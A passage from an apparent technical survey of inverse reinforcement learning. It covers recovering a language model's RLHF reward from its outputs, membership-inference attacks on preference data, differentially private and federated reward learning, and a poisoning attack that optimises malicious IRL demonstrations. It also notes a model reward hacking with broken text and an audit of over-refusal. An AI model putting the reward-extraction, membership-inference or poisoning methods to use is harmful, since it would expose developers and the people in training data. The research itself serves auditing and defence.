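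A jammer may not need the radar's true utility. If the aim is to predict the radar's next setting, a wrong utility that fits the masked responses could work just as well, as long as the radar keeps masking in the same way. At η = 1 in the example, the drone doesn't need a utility at all, because the radar chooses (2, 2) in response to either manoeuvre.

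## Recovering the reward behind a language model's training

The radar simulations never included a comparison of the adversary's recovered utility with the true one. This comparison is easy with language models, because a researcher can fine-tune a model on a known reward, run IRL on the text it generates, and compare the recovered reward with the known one.

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the baseline, the model as it was before RLHF. A company can keep its reward model secret, but anyone with access to the finished product can collect its answers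 and use them as demonstrations.

### Four steps with a known reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward for avoiding toxic language. The latest version of the paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. It describes four steps:

1. Take 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic online comments with human labels. Use 1,500 for training and 500 for testing, with equal numbers of each kind.
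2. Use a toxicity classifier as the known reward, so that less toxic text scores higher.
3. Fine-tune two small Pythia language models on this reward with PPO. They have 70 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers).
4. Fit a new reward by IRL, treating text from the fine-tuned model as good behaviour and text from the baseline as bad.

The recovered reward of a text o is R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b, where h(o) is a list of numbers that the baseline computes from the text. IRL fits only the weights w and the constant b. For a non-toxic text o⁺ and a toxic text o⁻, let x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻). IRL minimises a loss of −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative. The loss is −3 when the non-toxic text scores 3 higher than the toxic one, and 6 when it scores 3 lower.

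This is a form of maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrator's behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. The main experiments used a heavier penalty for wrong rankings, with a factor of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

### How much of the known reward came back

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified comments with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Their appendix gives lower accuracies for the test comments, 74.6% for the smaller model and 84.6% for the larger. The second figure is consistent with the "up to 85%" in the abstract. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, while the larger model's correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones.

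These accuracies measure agreement with human labels. The larger model's reward agreed with the known reward on only 72.0% of the test comments. Based on the published error rates, the known reward matched the human labels about 83% of the time. Two classifiers with these error rates would agree on about 70% of the comments even if their mistakes were unrelated. The recovered reward therefore detects toxicity, but there is hardly any evidence that it came from this particular reward model.

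The choice of training data may explain this. The IRL examples came from a pool of 1,500 sentences, the same number as the labelled training comments, and Joselowitz and colleagues write that they wanted to learn from "perfect demonstrations". The successful runs therefore seem to have used the labelled comments instead of text from the fine-tuned model. If so, this step was ordinary classifier training, and the known reward could not have influenced the result.

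In other runs, which the paper calls "poor", RLHF had barely changed the toxicity of the model's text. In these runs, the reward recovered from the smaller model detected none of the toxic test comments, and the one from the larger model detected 18.4%.

A smaller demonstration in the same paper did use the models' own output. The 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]", and the known reward was based on checking the adjective against lists of toxic and non-toxic words. RLHF reduced toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 completions to zero. The researchers then used IRL to compare non-toxic completions from the fine-tuned model with toxic ones from the baseline. Of the sentences classified as non-toxic using the recovered reward, 75% were non-toxic, and 90% of all the non-toxic sentences were classified correctly. This is better evidence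 that outputs can reveal a reward, although the researchers made the task easier by selecting only toxic completions from the baseline.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
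|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| RLHF with the known reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| RLHF with a reward from a "poor" run | 16.51% | 23.60% |

The recovered reward worked as well as the known one for the smaller model. The larger model provides little evidence either way, because even the known reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

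Toxicity is a narrow target, and many classifiers can detect it without data from the fine-tuned model. As with the frozen lakes, the experiment needs a baseline that doesn't use the demonstrator, such as an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier. If that classifier predicted the known reward as well as IRL did, IRL would have learned nothing specific about the model's training.

Two rewards can also classify the same texts correctly and still differ in many other ways. When Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a polite notice about deleting an article, the known reward hardly changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, while the reward recovered from the larger model fell from 18.28 to 7.75. Both rewards correctly classified both versions as non-toxic. But training a language model on the recovered reward would strongly favor the original wording, whereas training it on the known reward would not.

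Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group, measured this difference directly in *Learning from Failures*. They gave extra weight to pairs of texts that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or almost equally. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of true cases detected, and by the recovered reward's STARC distance from the known reward. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change this distance, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for opposite rewards.

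| IRL method | F1 (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on near-ties and misrankings | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on errors found with human or classifier labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The version that classified best was further from the known reward than ordinary IRL was. (The paper's text says this version had the lowest distance, but its figures contradict that claim.) Anyone who picked a method by its classification score would have picked the wrong one for finding out what the model had learned to value.

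### Larger models and broader rewards

*IR³* applies IRL to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and uses five existing reward models that cover qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Its method depends on a formula for what RLHF does to a model. If the penalty for moving away from the baseline has strength β, the ideal fine-tuned model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π_E(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

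where π_0 is the baseline's probability, R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the baseline gives two answers a probability of 10% each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 20% and 5%. The first has become twice as likely and the second half as likely, so their rewards differ by β ln 4, or about 1.39β.

Outsiders often can't see these probabilities, so *IR³* works from sampled answers alone:

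1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the baseline.
2. Let a separate neural network give each of the five answers a score.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and train the network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer.

The best possible guess depends only on the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability of giving each answer to the baseline's. By the formula above, that ratio determines the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Z(x) cancels because it is the same for all five answers.

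The five recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones. Only one reached 0.89, although the paper's introduction states that all five did. In 84% to 88% of pairs, the same answer scored higher under both the recovered and the known reward. With 5,000 sets of answers instead of 50,000, the correlation in one test fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Someone who can make relatively few queries could therefore still learn much about the reward.

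New models trained on the recovered rewards behaved much like the originals. In the comparison below, GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, and 50% means it chose the new model's answer as often as the original's.

| Model | Known reward earned | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the original's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
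| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original | 4.55 | 50% |

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Here it treated the original's answers as better than the baseline's.

These results are much stronger evidence of recovery than those of the toxicity study, because the recovered scores closely follow the known reward across several kinds of preference. But the formula assumes that RLHF has reached its ideal end point, and real training usually stops earlier. When it does, IRL recovers a reward that explains how the model's behaviour changed, which may differ from the reward the developer used. *IR³* accepts this limitation because it aims to explain the change.

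### Uncertainty about the recovered reward

All the methods so far return a single reward, although many rewards would fit the same text. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Bayesian IRL to produce a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a broad distribution over the weights w, then updates it with pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and the baseline. Weights that score the fine-tuned model's answers higher than the baseline's become more probable. The exact calculation is intractable, so the paper approximates the result with a normal distribution that treats the weights as independent.

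For the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, the average recovered reward ranked the fine-tuned model's answer above the baseline's in 77.3% of pairs for toxicity and 72.9% for helpfulness. On single texts, the reward's F1 for toxicity rose from 0.75 with a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.85 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Scale made little difference for helpfulness, where F1 rose from 0.630 to 0.645.

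Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. A new model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and were about as non-toxic as one trained on the known reward.

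Bou and colleagues credit this improvement to the narrower distribution. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive in five rounds or all at once, so dividing the data can't reduce ambiguity by itself. The later rounds more likely helped because they added data. A narrower distribution also isn't necessarily more accurate. In a comparison of one round with all five, the distribution shrank enormously while accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%.

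The uncertainty was more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the recovered reward separated the affected answers from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6. An auditor could use the variance to decide which reward estimates to ignore. It wouldn't reveal errors that all the rewards in the distribution share, such as those caused by assuming that a weighted sum of fixed features can represent the true reward.

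### Copying an objective and auditing it

A good reward model may take a company years of work and a large collection of human judgements. If a competitor can recover it from the product's answers, keeping it secret gives little protection. The same recovery could help a regulator or a safety team check what a model was trained to pursue without relying on the developer's account. The papers on language models mostly discuss auditing, but the same mathematics applies to copying.

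Auditors and competitors differ in what they can access. Joselowitz and colleagues, Bou and colleagues and *IR³* all compare the fine-tuned model with its baseline, which a developer can give to an auditor and withhold from everyone else. A competitor could use another company's baseline instead, but the recovered reward would then also reflect any differences between the two baselines that are unrelated to RLHF.

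A competitor may not need the reward to copy the model's behaviour. In the comparison above, DPO did this slightly better than RLHF with the recovered reward, and with less work. The reward is more valuable to someone who wants to score new answers or train several different models. The new models in *IR³* started from the same baseline as the original, so the results don't show how well a stolen reward would work on a competitor's own model.

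A copy of a model's behaviour is as hard for an auditor to understand as the original, so *IR³* breaks the recovered reward down into a sum of many small features and looks for those that are unusually high in examples of bad answers. In one test, on a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method found 19 suspicious features, which corresponded to standard refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Training with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

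This kind of audit needs about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so the auditor must already know what to look for. The results also depend on the prompts used to recover the reward. If the prompts are everyday questions, for example, the auditor may learn nothing about how the model acts when it controls a computer.

Recovering a reward from a model doesn't prove that the developer trained it with one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, an IRL method. The paper recovers a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model trained only to imitate examples. An auditor can use such a reward to describe the model's behaviour, but not as evidence of a hidden reward model.

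Outsiders can also study commercial models without a baseline if they assume more about the reward. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied a psychological model of polite speech to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the language model chooses which of eight options the speaker would say. The researchers assumed that the choice depends on three goals: to be informative, to be kind, and to appear to balance the two in a particular way. They inferred the weight of each goal, with a measure of uncertainty.

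Versions of the models that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative. But instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights considerably, and by more than they do for people. The weights therefore describe how a model behaves under particular instructions, not necessarily a fixed objective from its training. Murthy and colleagues also tracked smaller open models during fine-tuning and found that the choice of baseline seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback dataset. Someone who sees only the finished model could easily mistake behavior that came from the baseline for part of the reward. Nobody outside the companies can check the weights inferred for the commercial models against a known reward.

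Researchers have also used IRL as one component in work on extracting private data from language models.

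## Protecting the people whose choices train a reward model

The cases so far involved the secrets of whoever chose the goal, but the people whose behaviour or opinions train a reward model have secrets too. Recordings of a person's driving show where they live, work and get medical treatment. A doctor's decisions reveal patients' conditions as well as the doctor's own habits and mistakes, and ratings can reveal a person's politics or religion.

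Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who tells a chatbot about an early-onset Parkinson's diagnosis and asks about changing drugs. Few people fit that description, so it could identify the engineer without a name. A record can also expose someone who never used the chatbot. In one conversation from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, a user asks for a chief executive's home address, and the assistant supplies a home address and an email address.

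### Detecting a preference in the training data

A preference record consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer someone preferred. RLHF trains a reward model on these records, then uses its scores in PPO to adjust the language model.

DPO instead uses a reward implied by the language model's own probabilities. By the formula in the previous section, this reward is β times the logarithm of an answer's fine-tuned probability divided by its baseline probability, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the language model until the reward is higher for the preferred answers than for the rejected ones. The language model therefore trains on the recorded answers, while under PPO it trains on answers it generates.

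Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested which method makes membership inference easier. Their attacker already has a complete record and can look up the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each of the two answers, and the same for a reference model, such as the baseline. The score for a record with prompt x, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ is

π(y⁺ | x)/π_0(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x)/π_0(y⁻ | x)

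where π is the fine-tuned model and π_0 the reference. Suppose fine-tuning has made the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.6 times as likely. The score is 0.9, and the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data if this is above a chosen threshold. A record that the model never saw might have ratios of 1.1 and 0.95, for a score of 0.15.

The experiments used language models with up to 7 billion parameters and two datasets of paired texts. In the first, the texts are answers from Stack Exchange, and the one with more votes counts as preferred. In the second, they are based on IMDB film reviews, and the more positive one does. The table gives the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance.

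| Data and model | DPO, preferred answer only | DPO, rejected answer only | DPO, both answers | PPO, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, GPT-2 | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 0.515 |
| Stack Exchange, Open-llama-7b | 0.774 | 0.730 | 0.907 | 0.526 |
| Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.932 | 0.522 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| IMDB, Open-llama-7b | 0.594 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
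| IMDB, Mistral-7B | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO leaked a great deal and PPO almost nothing. The Mistral model trained with PPO also earned a higher average reward (−0.77) than the one trained with DPO (−1.04), so PPO's low leakage wasn't a result of weaker learning. An attacker doesn't need the exact reference model. Using the 3-billion-parameter Open-llama as the reference in an attack on Open-llama-7b lowered the score only from 0.907 to 0.882.

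Feng and colleagues attribute the lower IMDB figures to an easier task. Mistral-7B could distinguish preferred from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data, so the task required little memorisation of individual records. But for the two larger models, combining both answers worked no better than using one, which is odd if each answer carries some information.

The low figures may be partly due to the formula, which subtracts one ratio from the other. If DPO makes both answers much less likely, with ratios of 0.01 and 0.0001, the preferred answer has become 100 times more likely relative to the rejected one, but the score is only 0.0099. Subtracting the logarithms of the ratios would measure what DPO trains the model to increase, and might detect more. The low figures therefore don't show that the IMDB records are safe.

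The paper's theoretical argument that DPO leaks more is weaker than its experiments. Part of the argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, but the method with the higher bound needn't have the larger error. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the attacker's evidence of membership, but that bound is never above zero, the value for a pure guess.

### The reward model may still leak

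PPO's good result applies only to the finished language model. Feng and colleagues don't attack the reward model, which trains directly on the preference records. It learns to score each preferred answer above the rejected one, much as DPO does, so it could memorise the records just as well. Anyone with access to it could try to tell whether a record was used in training by checking for an unusually large gap between the scores of its two answers. A company that trains with PPO and then publishes its reward model, for example to help auditors, might expose the people whom PPO seemed to protect.

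The attack also has practical limits. The attacker needs the whole record in advance, along with the probability that the model gives to an answer the attacker supplies, and many chat services return only text. A high average score doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms, which matters more to someone who wants to accuse or blackmail a particular person. A better attack might avoid these limits, so a developer who wants assurance against future methods needs a guarantee such as differential privacy.

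### Private reward learning

Cho and Sun apply differential privacy only to the reward model. Their unit of protection is one whole preference record, including the prompt, both answers and the label. Many earlier methods protect only the label. This can hide an annotator's opinion, but it treats the prompt as public, so it would not protect the engineer with Parkinson's.

The method works as follows for a language model:

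1. Run each prompt and answer through a fixed public model, which turns the text into a list of numbers φ. In the main experiment there are 2,048 of them.
2. Define the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. Train only the weights, and leave the public model unchanged.
3. For each batch of records, compute the gradient from each record separately, shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length, add Gaussian noise, and update the weights.
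4. For each new prompt, let the public model write N answers, and return the one with the highest private reward.

Step 4 uses only the private reward model and public material, so it is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss. Training a language model on the private reward with PPO would also be post-processing, as long as the developer didn't reuse the private prompts. The public model must also not have been trained on the protected records.

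The reward model is a convenient place to add the noise because one record can change it by only a limited amount. The gradient from a record is the difference between the two lists φ⁺ and φ⁻, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. If each list has a norm of at most L, the gradient's norm is at most 2L. In DPO and PPO, the gradient involves the change in an answer's probability divided by the probability itself, which can be very large for an unlikely answer. A private version must often shorten these gradients, which distorts the training in addition to the effect of the noise.

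At ε = 0.5, ignoring the small δ, an attacker who starts out undecided can become at most 62% sure that a particular record was in the training data. At ε = 2, the limit is 88%. These limits apply to any attack, including attacks on the reward model, so the developer could publish the model. But they cover only one record. If one person contributed ten conversations, each protected at ε = 0.5, their combined ε would be 5, and the attacker could become more than 99% sure that this person took part.

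### The cost in theory

Cho and Sun measure the cost as the gap between the best possible policy and the one that the private reward produces. Each policy's value is its true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the baseline. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

d/(βn) + d/(βn²ε²)

where d is the number of weights in the reward model, n the number of records and β the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The second is smaller by a factor of nε². With 32,000 records and ε = 0.5, that factor is 8,000, which suggests that privacy is almost free. They also prove that no differentially private method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors once n exceeds roughly d/ε.

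The proof needs more data than this, however. It requires n to be at least (32L²/λ) · ln(d/q), where q is the accepted probability that the bound fails and λ measures how much φ⁺ and φ⁻ differ in the direction where they differ least. The average squared length of the difference is at most 4L² and is spread over d directions, so λ is at most 4L²/d. With 2,048 weights, the theorem therefore needs at least 125,000 records, about four times as many as the main experiment used. The bound describes how the loss from protecting privacy should shrink as data accumulate, but it guarantees nothing for that experiment.

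### Comparison with noise at every stage

The experiments compare this method with two alternatives. The first, private DPO, adds noise while training the language model directly on the records. The second adds noise at both stages of RLHF. It trains a private reward model on half the records, then uses the other half for a private policy update similar to PPO. Because each record is in only one half, both stages can use the full privacy budget, but each has only half the data.

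In simulations with seven features, 1,000 records and ε = 1, the results depended on the penalty. With a strong penalty (β = 2), the new method had a gap of 0.024, compared with 0.059 for noise at both stages and 0.270 for private DPO. Private DPO's gap was almost five times that of the baseline policy, so it did much worse than no training. With β = 1, the new method and private DPO both had a gap of 0.043. With β = 0.5 and only 100 records, private DPO did better, with a gap of 0.176 against 0.323 for the new method, because a weak penalty lets errors in the reward affect the policy more.

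The language model experiment used Gemma-2B-IT, a small public model from Google, with 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for training and 8,000 for testing. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer above the rejected one.

| Method | Numbers trained with noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 2,049 | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 102,400 | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
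| Noise at both stages | 102,400 in the policy stage | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

This comparison favours the new method because the rows use different kinds of score. Cho and Sun used the reward model's score for the first row. For the other two, they used the total probability that the trained language model gives to each answer. Long answers nearly always have a lower total probability than short ones, whichever is better, and DPO is designed to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to the baseline, not in absolute terms. A fairer test would have used the implied reward for DPO and the private reward model for the two-stage method.

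The table also doesn't show how good the final answers are. An accuracy of 59% on pairs is modest, and picking among many generated answers is a different task. The paper illustrates that task with the conversation about the chief executive, in which the user then asks for a phone number. The method returned an invented number when it had two or four candidate answers and a refusal when it had eight or more, presumably because the larger pools included a good one. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often a larger pool changes the answer in this way.

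Accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. Cho and Sun suggest that a weighted sum of fixed features can't do much better, with or without noise. The comparison doesn't include a run without noise, which would have tested this. If they are right, a developer could choose the strictest of these privacy budgets, ε = 0.5, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Keeping demonstrations on local computers

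The work so far in this section concerns stated preferences. For demonstrations, the main approach is to leave the data where people recorded it and share only what a local algorithm learns. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) conclude in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of recent work, that the literature has "only marginally addressed" privacy. They list data privacy as the main aim of just one of the IRL methods they discuss.

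That method comes from *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022). Several learners, which could be hospitals, each hold some of the demonstrations from a group of cooperating experts. Together, the learners infer the experts' rewards and constraints (the states and actions the experts never choose). In an inner loop, they hold the constraints fixed and fit reward weights by maximum causal entropy IRL. In an outer loop, they adjust the constraints to make the demonstrations more likely. After each step, they exchange and average their weights or gradients, until they agree.

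Liu and Zhu assume that a learner is unwilling to share its demonstrations, or even the average features and costs computed from them. But the messages in their algorithm can reveal such averages. In the outer loop, a learner's gradient is the total of each constraint feature in its demonstrations minus the total the current policy would produce. At the start of the second round, every learner sends its first gradient to all the others before mixing it with anyone else's. The others know the environment and the weights, so they can closely approximate the policy's total and add it back to recover the total from the demonstrations.

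Suppose a hospital has one patient's record, and one feature counts doses of a risky drug. Ignoring discounting, if the current policy would give two doses and the hospital sends a gradient of 3 for that feature, the patient received five. With many patients, the message reveals only their total doses, but a hospital that repeats the process after adding one patient would reveal the new patient's doses. The paper's theorems establish convergence and agreement between the learners, but don't limit what the messages reveal. Keeping data local doesn't protect them if someone can reconstruct them from the gradients, as *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* found for ordinary reinforcement learning.

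*Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (Millard and Baheri, 2026) presents a newer method that sends less data. Each robot runs maximum entropy IRL on its own demonstrations and sends its reward weights to a central server once. The server combines the rewards with a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average that takes distance into account. If one robot's reward peaks at position 2 and another's at position 4, an ordinary average has two lower peaks, while the barycenter has a single peak near 3. In 10×10 grids with ten robots, policies trained on the combined reward succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for ordinary averaging and 80.9% when each robot used its own reward. In two harder control tasks, the server had to divide the possible states so coarsely that the advantage over ordinary averaging shrank or disappeared.

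Millard and Baheri aim to keep a household's behaviour and floor plan from the server, but the weights reveal some of this. Once the local fit has converged, the average features of the demonstrations equal those of the fitted policy plus a known multiple of the weights. A server that knew the environment could therefore calculate the demonstrations' average features exactly, and one that knew a similar environment could estimate them. The weights also describe the household's preferences, which may be what its members most want to hide.

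Ordinary averaging has a privacy advantage over the barycenter that the success rates don't measure. A server needs only the sum of the robots' rewards to compute an average, and cryptographic methods for secure aggregation let it learn that sum without seeing any individual reward. Computing a barycenter requires each robot's reward separately, so this simple protection doesn't work for it.

### Adding differential privacy to IRL

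Millard and Baheri cite a 2023 paper by Gong and colleagues, *Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart ICUs with Differential Privacy*, which combines the two ideas for intensive care.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum entropy IRL needs only the demonstrations' average feature totals. A basic private method is therefore to add noise to these averages once and run IRL on the result, which is post-processing. This works if the transition probabilities are public or come from other data. The noisy averages might not match any real policy, but a penalty on large weights, like the one Millard and Baheri use, ensures that a solution still exists.

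In the earlier example, a hospital learns a reward from 200 doctors. If there are five features, each between 0 and 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9, then each feature's discounted total is at most 10. The analyst first averages each doctor's own runs, then averages over the doctors. Replacing everything from one doctor changes each of the five averages by at most 10/200 = 0.05, or 0.25 altogether. At ε = 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 0.25 is enough, and its standard deviation is 0.35 on averages that range from 0 to 10. With 20 doctors, the standard deviation would be 3.5, which could easily hide the differences the hospital wants to learn.

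The guarantee covers all of a doctor's data, so it also covers a patient whom only that doctor treated. For a patient whom three doctors treated, the privacy budget is 3. If the reward is a neural network that takes raw medical records as input, a few averages no longer summarise the data, and the analyst would have to add noise throughout training, as Cho and Sun do for preferences.

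## Malicious demonstrations in the training data

In the hospital example, the limit on how much one doctor can change the averages is meant to protect privacy, but it also restricts how much a dishonest doctor could skew the result. Many data collectors have no such limit. A company that gathers driving records from volunteers may not know who they are, and one person could submit thousands of runs that look normal but cause the algorithm to infer the wrong reward.

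Security researchers call the use of malicious training data "data poisoning". *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, studies how much harm it can do to maximum entropy IRL. Alipanah and Pant presented the attack earlier that year in a conference paper, *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (2025). The attacker supplies a share p of the demonstrations. An engineer who doesn't know this runs IRL on the whole dataset, trains a policy on the recovered reward and deploys it. The attacker wants this policy to earn as little true reward as possible, but the malicious demonstrations must resemble the genuine ones.

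### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker knows the environment, the true reward and the expert's demonstrations. All runs have the same number of steps, there is no discounting, and the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Let μ_E be the expert's average total of each feature per run, and μ_A the attacker's. The attack then works as follows:

1. Let x_t(s, a) be the probability that the attacker is in state s at step t and takes action a. This is an occupancy measure with a separate entry for each step.
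2. Choose x to minimise the expected true return.
3. Require the L2 distance between μ_A and μ_E to be at most κ.
4. Require x to obey the environment, so that the probability of being in a state at step t equals the probability of arriving there from step t − 1.
5. Turn x into a policy by dividing x_t(s, a) by the total probability of being in s at step t, then record runs of this policy.

The return and the environment's rules are linear in x, and the similarity bound is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. If each feature counts visits to one cell of a grid, κ = 2 lets the attacker move about 1.41 visits per run from one cell to another, since √(1.41² + 1.41²) ≈ 2.

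### Why matching averages exposes IRL

Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward whose noisy policy reproduces the average features of the dataset. With malicious demonstrations included, those averages are

(1 − p)μ_E + pμ_A = μ_E + p(μ_A − μ_E).

The target therefore moves by at most p times κ, which is 0.2 when p = 0.1 and κ = 2. IRL cannot detect the problem, because a real policy could produce the mixed averages.

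The return is a weighted sum of the same features, so the learned policy's true return is (1 − p)V_E + pV_A, where V_E and V_A are the true returns of the expert and the attacker. Alipanah uses this to prove that minimising the learned policy's return is the same as minimising the attacker's return, which justifies step 2.

According to the theorem, the loss is p(V_E − V_A), which is proportional to p, the share of demonstrations replaced. Replacing 10% of them therefore causes a tenth of the loss that replacing all of them would. This contradicts Alipanah's claim that a small share of malicious data does disproportionate harm.

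A small shift can still lower the return a lot if the features involved carry large rewards or penalties. For example, a shift of 0.2 is enough to move 0.14 visits per run from a goal with a reward of 10 to a cliff with a reward of −10, which lowers the return by 2.8.

The formula also applies only to the noisy policy that matches the averages. Suppose a robot must choose between a safe route and a shortcut, and the expert takes the safe route 55% of the time. If attackers supply 10% of the runs and always take the shortcut, the safe route's share falls to 49.5%. Under noisy choice with α = 1, the safe route's recovered advantage falls from 0.20 to −0.02. A noisy robot hardly changes its behavior, but a robot that always takes the action with the highest recovered value switches from always taking the safe route to always taking the shortcut. Its true loss is about 18 times the noisy robot's.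 An attacker who expected such a robot could do more harm by concentrating on close decisions.

Malicious data can also greatly change the recovered reward when the expert almost never does something. If the expert enters a dangerous area in one run out of 1,000 and the attackers enter it in every run, the combined rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The averages move by only 0.14, but the recovered penalty for entering falls from 6.9 to 2.2. A policy trained on this reward would enter the area for a gain of 3, which it would have refused without the malicious data.

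### Results in two gridworlds

Alipanah tested the attack in two simulated grids, both with a penalty of 1 for every step. In CliffWorld, an agent has 10 steps to reach a goal with a reward of 10 while avoiding cliff cells, which each carry a penalty of 10. In Four Rooms, it has 50 steps to get through narrow passages to a goal with a reward of 1, and one hazardous cell carries a penalty of 3.

Each dataset contained 1,000 runs. The share p of non-expert runs varied from 0 to 1, and κ went up to 10 in CliffWorld and 30 in Four Rooms. For comparison, Alipanah also mixed in runs from a random policy that satisfied the same similarity bound. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

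| Data | True return in CliffWorld | True return in Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | Highest | Highest |
| Expert and random | 50% random runs did about as much damage as 10% malicious ones | Somewhat higher than with malicious runs |
| Expert and malicious | Fell sharply over a wide range of p and κ | Stayed fairly high except at the largest p and κ |

In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a poster about CliffWorld, Alipanah and Pant (2025) put the loss from 10% malicious runs at about 10 units of return. They also found that the damage was much smaller if the attacker stayed close to the expert's features, even when p was high. This agrees with the formula, in which the damage depends on p times κ.

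In theory, the malicious runs had to do at least as much harm as the random ones, because the attacker picks the worst behaviour that the bound allows. The experiment measures the difference, but the published figures don't agree very well. In the conference paper, Alipanah and Pant report that 10% malicious runs did up to three times the damage of 10% random runs. If damage is proportional to p, the comparison with 50% random runs implies a factor of five. The two figures may come from different settings.

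Random runs also stopped getting more harmful once κ was large. This makes sense because loosening the bound further doesn't change a policy that can already act at random, whereas the attacker can use the extra freedom to do more harm.

The warning that 10% of the data can severely damage a policy therefore comes mainly from CliffWorld. Alipanah attributes the better results in Four Rooms to its larger number of states, longer runs and milder penalties. The penalties alone could explain much of the difference. The feature-matching formula implies that the loss is at most p times κ times the L2 norm of the reward weights. With one feature per cell, which fits the range of the published curves, the norm is about 24 for a goal and five cliff cells in CliffWorld and about 3 for Four Rooms. The step cost makes no difference because all runs have the same length. For p = 0.1, the upper limits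 are:

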